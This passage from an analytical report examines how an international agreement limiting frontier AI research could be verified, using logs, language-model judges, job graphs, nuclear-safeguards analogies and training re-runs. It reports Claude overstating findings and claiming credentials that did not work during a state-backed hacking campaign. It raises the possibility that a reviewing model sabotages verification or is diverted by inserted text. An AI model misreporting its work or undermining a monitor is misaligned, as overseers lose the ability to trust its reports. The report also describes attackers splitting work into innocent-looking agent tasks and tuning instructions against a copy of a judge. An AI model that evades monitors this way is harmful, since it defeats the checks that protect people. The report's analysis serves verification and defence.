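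Scher and Thiergart think limiting the connections between chips is more promising. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry the text a finished model produces, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. The group can therefore serve customers but can't join a huge training job spread over many groups.

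This design is meant to stop large training runs and would do little to limit research. If the 128 chips were H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak, they could perform 10^21 FLOP in about five and a half hours without using the outside link. That is enough compute for about half of Barnett's innovations.

Baker and colleagues likewise limit their proposals to computing that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. Even within that range, their power-meter check needs further research, because it requires predicting how much power a declared job should draw. The check would miss an experiment on eight chips, whose power draw would fall within the margin of error.

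### Language models as judges

If inspectors can get the text, only another language model can read all of it fast enough. When researchers introduced the MT-Bench benchmark in 2023, they reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80 per cent of the time about which of two answers was better, roughly as often as people agreed with one another. Today's models are far stronger. But choosing the better answer is much easier than inferring a company's purpose, and people reading the same transcript may not agree on the purpose either.

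Agreement is also a misleading measure when the thing sought is rare. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 10,000 sessions, where a session is one agent's work on one task. Each flags 100 of them as prohibited, but only 40 are the same sessions. The reviewers agree on 9,880 sessions, or 98.8 per cent. Two reviewers who each flagged 1 per cent *at random* would agree on 98.02 per cent. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

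κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is about 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. An operator could truthfully advertise 98.8 per cent agreement even though the two reviewers disagree on most of the sessions that matter.

Scher raises further problems with having AI systems screen code for restricted research. Outside inspectors would need to know that the correct review took place every time, that the reviewing model was competent, that nobody had inserted text to divert it from its task, and that it was not trying to sabotage verification. METR had a similar worry about GPT-5.6 Sol, which it used to read the July transcripts. A verifier could at least use a reviewing model from a different developer than the agents', though the reviewer and the agents might have learnt similar habits from similar data.

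### A million sessions

Suppose a judge much better than any yet demonstrated flags 95 per cent of prohibited sessions and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of permitted ones. An operator logs 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are prohibited.

| | Prohibited sessions | Permitted sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

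Fewer than 1 per cent of the flags are right (95 out of 10,094). A flag has a likelihood ratio of 95, which is usually strong evidence, but the prior odds were 1 to 9,999.

The same judge would appear very accurate in a test at a frontier laboratory today. About 94 per cent of Anthropic's research computing in the July sample went to capability work. If 94 per cent of sessions were of the kind the judge is meant to flag, more than 99.9 per cent of its flags would be correct. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, but the work is common today because nobody has yet banned it. A verifier that tested its classifier before an agreement took effect, and reported only the share of correct flags, would greatly overstate how reliable those flags would be afterwards.

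In the invented example, half the flags would be right only if the judge wrongly flagged no more than about one in 10,500 permitted sessions. Anthropic's transcript system shows that low flag rates are achievable. It flags at most about 0.2 per cent of what it reads, so its false-alarm rate can't be much higher. But a system can always flag fewer sessions by missing more of the ones it should catch. If the judge in the example had a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent and still caught 95 per cent of the sessions it should, about 4.5 per cent of its flags would be right.

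Showing that a judge is good enough would also take work. By a standard rule of thumb, if a judge raises no false alarms on n permitted sessions, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 10,500 would therefore take about 31,500 sessions that someone had already confirmed as permitted, with no false alarms.

The same people would also get false alarms repeatedly. Even if the errors were random, a small company that runs 500 permitted sessions a year would have a 99 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. But the errors wouldn't be random, and a university group that studies scaling would get false alarms far more often than a bank that uses agents to write reports, because the group's permitted work contains the same patterns as frontier research.

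### What a second review changes

Nobody should accuse a state because of one flag, so a second reviewer with the same error rates could examine all 10,094 flags. This helps less if the two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. In the table, some false alarms have features that always fool the second reviewer too, and the second reviewer judges the rest independently.

| Review | Prohibited sessions still flagged | Permitted sessions still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
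|---|---|---|---|
| First judge only | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second review, no shared mistakes | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Second review, 10% of false alarms fool both | 90 | 1,090 | 8% |
| Second review, 50% of false alarms fool both | 90 | 5,050 | 1.8% |

If the two reviewers' mistakes are fully independent, the second review removes 99 per cent of the false alarms and loses only five prohibited sessions. If both reviewers wrongly flag half of the false alarms, most of that benefit disappears. Running the same language model twice would probably give results close to the bottom row, since a published scaling recipe that looks suspicious on the first reading will look suspicious again.

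The second reviewer should therefore examine different evidence. If the first read the agent's instructions and actions, the second could compare the code behind the hashes with published methods, which would clear the university group regardless of what its agents had written. This comparison is slower and requires access that an operator may resist, but the verifier would request files from about 10,000 sessions instead of a million.

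Human reviewers offer good independent judgement, but they are scarce. At 50 cases a week, the rate at Anthropic, they would need nearly four years to review the first judge's flags. If an independent second review filtered those flags first, 190 would remain, or about four weeks' work.

More review of the flagged sessions would not find the five prohibited sessions that the first judge missed. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged sessions would have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of including any of them. The verifier could estimate what share of prohibited sessions the judge catches by planting some of its own among the real ones. If the judge flagged 95 out of 100 planted sessions, the true rate for sessions of that kind would probably be between 89 and 98 per cent.

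The planted sessions would have to resemble the work of somebody trying to hide. An operator with a copy of the judge could rewrite its agents' instructions until the judge stopped flagging their work, and a catch rate measured on careless violations would not apply to that operator. A fairer test would give the people who write the planted sessions the same copy and let them practise against it.

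## Can many innocent-looking jobs reveal a forbidden project?

A judge that reads one session at a time can miss a forbidden project even if it judges each session correctly, because an operator can divide the work so that no single session breaks a rule. The verifier then has to find the jobs that belong together and judge them as one piece of work.

### Joining jobs into a graph

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Here each point is a job, and a line joins two jobs if they share code, a dataset, an account or a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model), or if one reads a result that the other wrote. A signed log with a hash for every file contains most of what the verifier needs to draw the lines.

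Suppose an operator ran 10,000 jobs last month, including these ten (all invented):

| Job | Account | What it looks like alone | Reads | Writes | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | Cleaning text for a search engine | Public web pages | Text file T | none |
| 2 | Speech | Testing a fix to an optimiser | T, optimiser code O | Losses L1 | 3 × 10^18 |
| 3 | Chatbot | Testing an optimiser | T, O | Losses L2 | 3 × 10^20 |
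| 4 | Finance | Fitting a curve to some numbers | L1, L2 | A forecast | none |
| 5 | Chatbot | Training a language model | T, O | Checkpoint K1 | 6 × 10^21 |
| 6 | Translation | Updating a model | K1, T, O | Checkpoint K2 | 6 × 10^21 |
| 7 | Legal | Updating a model | K2, T, O | Checkpoint K3 | 6 × 10^21 |
| 8 | Support | Choosing a model for customers | K3 | Benchmark scores | negligible |
| 9 | Search | Removing spam | Public web pages | List of spam sites | none |
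| 10 | Speech | Retraining a speech recogniser | Recordings | Speech model | 10^18 |

If the verifier draws a line for every shared item, it joins far too much. Nearly all training jobs use the same public software library, so the speech recogniser ends up in one huge group with everything else. The verifier can correct for this by weighting each line according to how rare the shared item is:

weight = log₂(N / n)

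where N is the number of jobs in the log and n is the number that use the item. A library that 9,000 jobs use has a weight of 0.15. The public web pages, which 2,000 jobs read, get 2.3, and an account that ran 500 jobs gets 4.3. Only six jobs touched text file T, so it gets 10.7, and a checkpoint that only two jobs touched gets 12.3.

Now the verifier deletes every line with a weight below 8. Jobs 9 and 10 drop out, because they shared only an account and common public material with the others. Jobs 1 to 8 stay connected, although seven different accounts ran them. Together, these jobs show somebody cleaning general text, trying a new optimiser at two sizes, forecasting its effect, training a model in three stages and testing it on general benchmarks.

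The checkpoints also let the verifier add up the training across jobs. Jobs 5, 6 and 7 each stay below the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft agreement would require approval, but together they put 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP into one model. A rule that counts all the training behind a model would catch these jobs, which would pass if counted separately, but only if the verifier can trace the checkpoints.

An operator could try to break the lines by changing one comma in T, which would give the file a new hash. If the log is complete, that doesn't work, because the log also has an entry for the job that made the altered copy, and the line runs through that entry. An engineer who reads the forecast on one screen and types a setting into another is harder to deal with, because the two jobs then share no file.

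The cut-off of 8 is also a matter of judgement. In a company where everybody works from the same private code, a low cut-off merges unrelated teams into one supposed project, and a high one splits real projects. Even when jobs are grouped perfectly, the grouping doesn't show what the project is for, because a group of universities training an open model for teaching could leave records of the same eight jobs.

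### Multiplying weak signs

A connected group usually contains many small hints and nothing decisive. Each hint has a likelihood ratio, and the ratios of independent hints multiply. Say that 1 group in 1,000 is a forbidden project, and that each hint is 1.5 times as common in forbidden projects as in permitted ones:

| Independent hints | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a forbidden project |
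|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.75% |
| 10 | 58 | 5.5% |
| 20 | about 3,300 | 77% |

So twenty hints that are each nearly worthless can together be fairly strong evidence, but hints from the same group are rarely independent. A company that follows a published training recipe may use general web text, train at several sizes, fit a curve and run general benchmarks, all because the recipe includes them. A verifier who counts these as four hints is counting one decision four times. If twenty hints come from five such decisions, the combined ratio is 7.6, and the probability is still under 1 per cent.

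The correct calculation takes each hint in the light of the ones before it:

combined ratio = LR(s₁) × LR(s₂ given s₁) × LR(s₃ given s₁ and s₂) × …

The second factor compares how common hint s₂ is among forbidden and permitted projects that *already show* s₁. If s₂ always accompanies s₁ in both kinds of project, the factor is 1 and s₂ adds nothing. In most real cases, s₂ adds something, but less than it would on its own. If the first hint from each of the five decisions has a ratio of 1.5 and each of the other fifteen hints adds a factor of 1.1, the combined ratio is about 32 and the probability that the project is forbidden is about 3 per cent.

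To estimate these factors, a verifier could count how often the hints occur together in projects it has already cleared. It would have few confirmed violations to compare them with, so it would have to estimate half of each ratio from planted examples or guesswork. A cautious verifier would count hints that probably share a cause as one and look for evidence outside the log. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, three based on chips and sensors and three on people, including interviews and whistleblower programmes. An employee who had heard a manager explain the project's aim would add far more than another log entry, though one who had only noticed the same scaling ladder would add little.

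A report that lists only the hints a verifier found can be badly misleading, even if every entry is accurate, because missing hints are evidence too. If a hint appears in 30 per cent of forbidden projects and 20 per cent of permitted ones, finding it multiplies the odds that a project is forbidden by 1.5, and not finding it multiplies them by 0.875 (70 per cent divided by 80). Suppose the verifier looked for sixty independent hints like this and found twenty. The twenty found would multiply the odds by about 3,300, but including the forty missing ones reduces that to about 16, and the probability that the project is forbidden falls from 77 per cent to 1.6 per cent.

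### Searching until something turns up

A verifier with a whole country's logs might have 5,000 connected groups to search. If it records 40 features of each group, it can form 9,880 different combinations of three features. Suppose each combination occurs by chance in only one innocent group in 10,000. Even if every group is innocent, the verifier should expect about 4,900 matches, an average of nearly one per group. An inspector could therefore truthfully report that many innocent operators show a pattern found in only one innocent group in 10,000.

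The verifier can prevent this by choosing the pattern before reading the log. If it fixes one combination in advance, it should expect 0.5 chance matches among 5,000 groups. It should also decide in advance which links count and where the cut-off lies, since either choice can make an innocent group look suspicious. To prove that it did so, it could hand over a hash of the written test before opening the log and reveal the test afterwards, the same method operators use for their code.

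Nobody can foresee every kind of violation, so inspectors will sometimes notice an odd pattern that they weren't looking for. They can treat it as a lead and test it on data that played no part in suggesting it. The next month's log may be a poor choice, because an innocent group, such as university researchers studying scaling, would repeat the same pattern. Inspectors would do better to write down what the code behind the hashes should contain if their suspicion is right, and then examine that code or another different kind of evidence in the same way.

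### How nuclear inspectors judge a whole state

Nuclear inspectors had to learn to look beyond single sites. For two decades the IAEA concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and each year it reported in almost the same words that no safeguarded material had gone missing. In 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had been secretly working on several ways to enrich uranium. *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (Mayhew, 2021) traces how the agency moved from checking whether declarations were correct to also checking whether they were complete, and eventually to judging each state as a whole.

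Under the state-level concept, IAEA staff analyse how a particular state could acquire material for a bomb, given its facilities and technical abilities (IAEA, *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards*, 2014). One path might run from a declared reactor to a hidden plant that separates plutonium, and another from undeclared uranium to a hidden enrichment plant. From these paths, the staff derive technical objectives, which are the things inspectors must be able to detect. *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* (Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues, 2015) describes ranking these objectives so that inspections go where the risk of proliferation is greatest.

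For each state, an IAEA team compares everything the agency knows, including the state's own accounts, inspectors' measurements, published material and information from other governments. The agency reaches a conclusion every year, once it has finished the necessary checks and resolved the inconsistencies. The IAEA says that its analysis of the paths a state could take to acquire material for a nuclear weapon involves no judgement about whether the state intends to follow one.

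An AI verifier could similarly write down the steps by which an operator might turn an idea into a stronger general-purpose model, then check which steps appear in each connected group. Jobs 1 to 8 cover nearly a whole path. Because the verifier writes the path before reading the log, it also fixes its hypothesis in advance. Scher thinks the IAEA's practice of systematically reading open scientific literature would transfer easily to public AI research. But the physics of fissile material limits the number of paths to a bomb, and nobody can list the paths to a better algorithm with the same confidence.

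Not all states accepted that such a broad assessment could be neutral. Some openly questioned the concept at the agency's board in June 2012, eight years after the agency first used the name. Mayhew reports that Russia accused the staff of taking decisions "behind closed doors", and that several states feared political or subjective conclusions. A year earlier, the board had found Syria in breach of its obligations, based largely on American intelligence, and some governments were uncomfortable with relying on such a source. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) also recorded questions about whether the agency could collect and vet all the data the concept required.

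The agency's first attempt to explain itself, a 2013 report, made things worse. Rockwood writes in *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the report met a "decidedly vitriolic response". According to Mayhew, one senior official told the board that two of the key terms meant different things, while another said they meant the same thing.

The agency then spent a year answering states' questions, including in six technical meetings. It promised that the concept would create no new rights or obligations, and it published a closed list of six factors that its staff may consider. They include a state's nuclear industry, which is fairly factual, and the nature and scope of its cooperation, which leaves more room for opinion. Mayhew says that even some of the louder critics received the 2014 document well, although Russia kept complaining that states had to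 trust the staff's choice of information.

By the end of 2019 the agency had state-level approaches for 131 states. That figure measures how widely the method was accepted but doesn't show how many hidden programmes it would find. An AI verifier could avoid part of this dispute by agreeing its paths, links and cut-offs with the parties before using them.

### Looking for split payments

Banks search for split transactions every day, with less encouraging results. An American bank must report any cash transaction above $10,000, so a person with $38,000 to hide might make four deposits of $9,500 at different branches, which is called structuring. Bank software looks for it by linking deposits through shared owners, addresses, phone numbers and dates, and adding them up.

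Banks file far more reports of suspicious activity than investigators can follow up, so most reports lead to no visible action. Some of these are still useful, because police can search them when a name comes up in a later case. The number is high partly because a bank can face a large fine for missing a criminal but faces little penalty for reporting an honest customer, so it reports when in doubt. A verifier that feared missing a secret project more than raising a false alarm would probably do the same.

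Even a correctly identified pattern can have an innocent cause. American law makes it a crime to split cash deposits *in order to* avoid the report that banks must file on amounts over $10,000, even if the money was earned legally. But a shop may make frequent small deposits because its insurance covers only $10,000 in cash.

An AI agreement could likewise forbid operators to split a training job to stay under a threshold. The verifier would have to prove that the operator split the job for that purpose, which is a much narrower purpose than building a stronger general-purpose model. The three-stage training in jobs 5 to 7 would be good evidence of it. The operator should have a chance to explain before anyone imposes a penalty, because it may have an innocent reason, like the shop with limited insurance.

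### Recognising an AI campaign from its parts

AI companies already have to piece together activity that customers spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company named GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The attackers' software divided the work into small technical tasks for separate Claude agents, such as scanning for weaknesses or testing whether a password worked. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and security firms do similar work for clients who want their defences tested.

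The operation's sustained activity triggered detection, and Anthropic's investigators then took ten days to map its full extent, banning accounts as they identified them. Once they had put the requests together, they could measure patterns that no single request showed. At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, several each second, far too fast for a person. The agents also took in much more data than they wrote out, a sign that they were analysing stolen files and not explaining something to a human reader.

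Claude had also written files recording the progress of each attack so that other operators could take over. Similar hand-over notes in a research log would give a verifier a summary of the project. The verifier would need to check them against the log entries, though, because Claude often overstated its findings in this campaign and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a case closer to AI research. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says three Chinese laboratories did this with Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless on its own. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands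 of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

The links between accounts included internet addresses, payment methods, details attached to the requests and coordinated timing, all of which a verifier would put in a graph. Anthropic traced one campaign to the laboratory MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and the timing matched its public product plans. However, one reseller network mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, so a group based on that network alone would have included innocent people.

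Both accounts come from Anthropic, which competes with the three laboratories, and neither gives the number of suspicious groups that turned out to be harmless. Without that number, nobody can calculate how reliable the method is. Anthropic also had the text of the requests, and it was enforcing rules against hacking and fraudulent accounts, which apply whatever the customer's larger aim.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a sweep of 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states. Anthropic could sort the activity into roughly 35 distinct research efforts, but it had less success determining their purposes. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some could have served harmful as well as useful ends, and in discussing its biological cases, Anthropic says that a user's intent in such highly technical work cannot be reliably identified.

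## What does comparing logs with declared plans show?

After grouping the right jobs together, a verifier still has to work out what the project was for. If the operator filed a research plan before the first job, the verifier can instead check whether the jobs fit the plan, which is easier. The plan would be another signed entry in the log, so the operator could not change it later.

The Additional Protocol is an agreement that gives nuclear inspectors at the IAEA more information and access. A state that accepts it must declare, among other things, its general plans for developing its nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. These plans give inspectors a rough idea of what to expect, but a plan for AI research would need far more detail before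 anyone could compare it with individual jobs.

### What a checkable plan contains

Suppose a company wants to train a model that predicts the products of chemical reactions. Its plan might look like this (all invented):

| Item | What the company declares | Where the verifier looks |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does training on reaction records help a language model predict what a reaction produces? | No single field |
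| Methods | A published training recipe | Hash of code, then the code itself |
| Models | One published language model with a billion parameters | The checkpoint that each job reads |
| Data | Chemistry papers and reaction records | Hash of data |
| Largest job | 10^20 FLOP | FLOP of each job |
| Total computation | 40 jobs, so at most 4 × 10^21 FLOP | Number of jobs and the sum of their FLOP |
| Tests | Predicting reactions that the model has not seen | Test commands and the hashes of test files |
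| Expected artefacts | One model and one paper | Files that the last jobs write |

The company puts the plan's number in the entry for each job, and the verifier collects the jobs with that number. Counting them and adding up their FLOP takes a few lines of code. The data already exist when the company files the plan, so it can declare their hash in advance. Code changes with every bug fix, so the verifier has to ask for the files and read them. (It might also re-run a job from its saved checkpoints to confirm that the chips did what the entry describes.)

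No field confirms the question. The verifier can judge only whether the rest of the work would be a sensible way to answer it.

### Forty jobs planned, forty-six logged

When the project ends, the log shows 46 jobs. One used 5 × 10^20 FLOP, and an agent ran a test of general reasoning that was not in the plan.

The six extra jobs mean very little. If jobs are independent events and a project like this one averages 40, the count follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3. An honestly declared project would reach 46 or more jobs about 19 per cent of the time. The real spread is probably wider, since one bad setting can make an agent restart a dozen jobs at once.

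Now suppose the company had hidden enough other work among the chemistry jobs to raise the average to 50. A count of exactly 46 would be only 1.3 times as probable as it is for an honest project. When the IAEA (2022) tests whether nuclear material is missing, it generally sets a low probability of a false alarm, such as 1 per cent, according to its safeguards glossary. At 1 per cent, the AI verifier would query the chemistry project only if it reached 56 jobs, so a dishonest company could add fifteen extra jobs without prompting a query.

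Somebody chose the size of the large job before it started, so the size is not random variation. The job is five times the declared maximum and equals an eighth of the computation in the whole plan. Eight H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed would need about 43 hours for it, against 9 hours for the largest job the company declared. The job departs from the plan but does not break the limit on training, because it is a twentieth of the size at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require approval.

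There are harmless explanations. An agent may have copied a setting from another project, or the method may have worked so well that the company trained the final version for longer. The verifier should ask which it was and look at the data. Either explanation is plausible if the job used only chemistry papers and reaction records, but neither is plausible if it used general web text.

The reasoning test could be harmless too. Training on one subject can damage a model's other abilities, so the evaluator in the alignment study by Chen and colleagues ran general tests to check for such damage. The verifier needs to know which model the agent tested and what it did next. If it tested the finished chemistry model once and stopped, it was probably checking for damage. But if it tested the model from the large job, changed the method and trained again, the company was probably trying to improve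 general reasoning, and the two departures from the plan were part of the same work.

### Does registration take away the excuses?

Scher thinks registration may make violations harder to excuse, since they could only mean that someone misclassified a plan or evaded the register. The argument works well for the large chemistry job because the company wrote down and signed a limit of 10^20 FLOP, so it cannot claim that the limit was unclear.

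The argument is weaker for a rule about the expected effects of research, because Scher accepts that those effects are hard to predict. The company could keep to its plan in every detail, and its way of selecting reaction records could still turn out to make general-purpose models much cheaper to train. Nobody would have evaded the register, and though one could call the approval a classification error, the assessor may have judged the plan as well as anyone could at the time.

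The approval also gives the company a new excuse, because it can answer any accusation by pointing out that the verifier let the work go ahead. A dishonest company that had suspected the wider effect and left it out of the plan could give the same answer. Registration does, however, make it harder for a company to claim it didn't know the limits.

Scher's two possibilities also leave out researchers who file an honest plan and then drift away from it. There is good evidence from medicine on how often that happens, because many countries require researchers to register a clinical trial before it starts and list the outcomes they will measure. This is meant to stop them from measuring many things and reporting only those that came out well.

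### How often clinical trials depart from their plans

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines that require authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change. For each trial, the researchers looked for the last plan from before the trial began, using the full protocol if it was public and the registry entry if it was not. Two people compared the plan with the published report, and a senior academic then repeated the comparison. A change counted as correct reporting if the trial's authors had declared it.

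Even with that allowance, 58 of the 67 trials (87 per cent) had discrepancies. Authors correctly reported 76 per cent of primary outcomes, the main measures of whether a treatment works, but only 55 per cent of secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial, without disclosing that these were new. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check, so people would need at least 1,000 hours to check 1,000 plans of similar complexity.

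The checking seems to have been reliable, since Goldacre and colleagues know of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies they identified. They did not try to judge motives, but they cite an earlier review in which eight studies examined whether changing the outcomes had helped the results look statistically significant. It had in half the trials, which suggests that carelessness was not the only cause.

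In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the replies of 20 research teams to 23 published letters of correction, and found inaccurate or problematic statements in nearly all the replies. Some teams had misunderstood the rules. One thought it was enough to fix the outcomes before anyone saw the results, although the trial had already started. Another objected to the rule that each date on which it measured depression and anxiety counted as a separate outcome, which gave its trial 21 unplanned outcomes. A trial of blood-pressure drugs had several conflicting sets of outcomes, all supposedly fixed in advance. An AI agreement could prevent some of these arguments by allowing only one plan per project and defining what counts as a job, including whether a restart after a crash is a new job.

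If AI projects departed from their plans as often as these trials did, finding a mismatch would be very weak evidence of a violation. Even if every forbidden project had one, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.87, or about 1.15, which would raise the probability of a violation from 1 to about 1.2 per cent. But only 19 per cent of the trials failed to report a planned primary outcome at all. A mismatch that was equally rare among permitted AI projects could have a likelihood ratio of up to about 5, which would raise the probability from 1 to about 5 per cent. The verifier should therefore give much more weight to which item fails to match than to how many do.

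The problem may be smaller for AI companies than it was in the medical trials. A researcher who changed an outcome risked little, and the journals published only 40 per cent of the letters that pointed out such changes. An AI company facing an international inspection would presumably take more care. It could also amend a plan in minutes. An agreement could follow the principle behind CONSORT and allow any amendment that the company signs, with a reason, before the job that needs it. The chain hashes would show whether the amendment came before the job. Somebody would also have to assess the amendments, because a company that filed one before every job would be recording its work as it went rather than following a plan.

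### Correct and complete declarations

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything it should. The chemistry company could file a correct plan for one project while running a second without filing a plan for it. Four years after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA's board reaffirmed that safeguards agreements should be designed to verify both correctness and completeness, according to a timeline from the US Department of Energy (2021).

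In states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA looks for the diversion of declared material, for undeclared production at declared sites, and for undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. An AI company could similarly swap the data in a planned job, add a job that the plan does not cover, or run a whole project without a plan.

The verifier checks correctness by looking in the log for each item in the plan, and completeness by looking for a plan that covers each job in the log. In the chemistry example, a verifier who worked only from the plan could confirm the declared tests but miss the undeclared test of general reasoning. Nuclear inspectors have no list of everything that happened in a country, so they also rely on sources such as satellite images and environmental samples. An AI verifier with the log can go through every job and identify those that no plan covers.

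A plan must also arrive early enough for somebody to assess it. States once had to give the IAEA preliminary designs for a new nuclear facility only 180 days before nuclear material went in. Since its board approved a change in 1992, the agency has asked for the designs as soon as a state decides to build. If an AI company filed a research plan a minute before the first job, the plan would prove what the company intended but leave no time to object.

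When records, reports and inspectors' observations disagree, the IAEA calls it a discrepancy and looks for an innocent cause or some other satisfactory explanation. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors can visit certain places to resolve a question or inconsistency, usually with at least 24 hours' notice, but not to check a state's declarations mechanically. In training material from PNNL, an American national laboratory, Laura Rockwood recalls that the aim was to settle such matters "at a technical level as opposed to a political level". If the state's information and explanations are still inadequate, the agency can seek a special inspection, which involves formal consultations with the government.

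The verifier could take a similar first step with the chemistry company by asking an engineer for the code and data behind the large job, without accusing the company or its government of anything. The company may worry about its trade secrets, as nuclear operators do. The protocol lets a state request arrangements that protect commercially sensitive information, provided that inspectors can still resolve the question. Showing an inspector the files for only one of the 46 jobs would be a modest arrangement of this kind. How much an unanswered question should count against the company depends on the standard of proof.

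### What a mismatch or a match proves

A mismatch between the log and the declared plan proves that the operator did something it had not declared. If the agreement makes plans binding, that is a breach whatever the purpose of the work, and a verifier can establish it from the plan and the log. The mismatch does not prove that the work was forbidden research, because a permitted project may overrun its plan too. It is stronger evidence of forbidden research if the operator could easily have filed an amendment and did not.

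A match proves that the recorded work stayed within the declared limits. How much that rules out depends on the limits. The chemistry plan allows up to 4 × 10^21 FLOP, about four times what a typical innovation in Barnett's catalogue took, so the limit on computation rules out very little. The limit on data rules out far more, because 40 jobs that read only chemistry papers and reaction records would be a poor way to develop a general-purpose model. But an operator with a hidden aim can write a plan that fits that aim. If agent-0412's employer had registered a comparison of two optimisers at six sizes, the scaling ladder would have matched the plan exactly, and the verifier would know no more about why the company wanted the comparison.

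Matching a vague plan doesn't provide even that limited reassurance. Suppose an operator declares that it will "improve the efficiency of language models using suitable methods and data", in jobs of up to 10^22 FLOP. The chemistry project and the ladder would both fit this plan. If 90 per cent of permitted projects and 10 per cent of forbidden ones match a precise plan, a match lowers the probability of a violation from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. If all projects of both kinds match a vague plan, the probability stays at 1 per cent.

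Goldacre and colleagues also found plans that were too imprecise to check, in trial registries. They suggest that the published report should disclose this, because the risk of bias is similar to that from misreporting a clear plan. An AI verifier would need to object when the plan is filed, since a plan that fits any log will never produce a mismatch. It could test a new plan against old logs from unrelated projects and reject the plan if many of them fit. Researchers who don't know where their work will lead could still file a precise plan for the next two weeks, with a low limit on computation, and then file another.

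## Can a training record be checked against the finished model?

The limit on data was the most useful part of the chemistry company's plan, but it helps the verifier only if the chips used the declared data. The hash in a log entry cannot show whether they did. The verifier can check by re-running parts of the training and comparing the results with the operator's model. This requires the operator to keep a training transcript, which contains the code, the data in the order they were used in training, the settings and a series of saved checkpoints.

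### Re-running the training in pieces

Training is a long chain of small steps. At each step, the code reads a batch of data, works out how to change each of the model's weights (another word for its parameters) to reduce the loss, and changes them slightly:

W_(t+1) = W_t − η × g(W_t, batch t)

Each training step finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves the model's weights the opposite way. The learning rate scales the size of the change. Anyone who has the weights before a step, the batch of data and the settings can calculate the weights after it, so a verifier can check a claim about a hundred thousand steps one step at a time.

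Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this into a procedure:

1. During training, the operator saves the weights at regular intervals. It also records the settings, which data went into each batch, and a hash of those data.
2. The operator encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date.
3. The verifier examines the starting weights. Training from scratch begins with random numbers, so a statistical test can show whether the weights fit the declared random distribution. If the operator started from an existing model, it needs a transcript for that model too.
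4. The verifier chooses some segments, each covering the steps between two saved checkpoints. It loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the steps with the recorded data.
5. The verifier measures the distance between its own weights and the operator's later checkpoint. It accepts the segment if the distance is within a set tolerance.

The test in step 3 stops an operator from passing off a partly trained model as an untrained one. Jia and colleagues tried it on ResNet-20, a small image-recognition model. The weights stopped passing as random after an average of seven training steps, when the model was still barely better than chance at recognising images. The chemistry company started from a published language model, whose makers may not have kept a transcript. If they did not, the verifier could compare the starting weights with the published file.

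### Why an honest re-run gives a different answer

Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit number format common in AI work. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. But if the chip first adds 1 to −65,504, the result rounds back to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

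An AI chip splits long sums among thousands of units that work in parallel, and different chips split them differently. Badash and colleagues found a short calculation that gives 0 on an Nvidia L40S and 0.0020 on an Nvidia A100. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that delays in reading memory can also change the order of operations.

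These errors build up because each step starts from the result of the one before. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20 for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same starting weights, data order and settings. The two resulting models were 0.96 times as far apart as two models trained independently. When they repeated single steps from saved weights, the gap was 0.001 on the same scale.

Software settings that force repeatable operations reduced the gap for the whole run to 0.57, but they slowed training and made the model less accurate. They did not help with a larger model, ResNet-50. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that such settings can make training repeatable on one platform, but generally not across chip designs or software versions. A verifier may therefore need the same type of chip as the operator, which could be hard to get if a state uses its own secret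 design.

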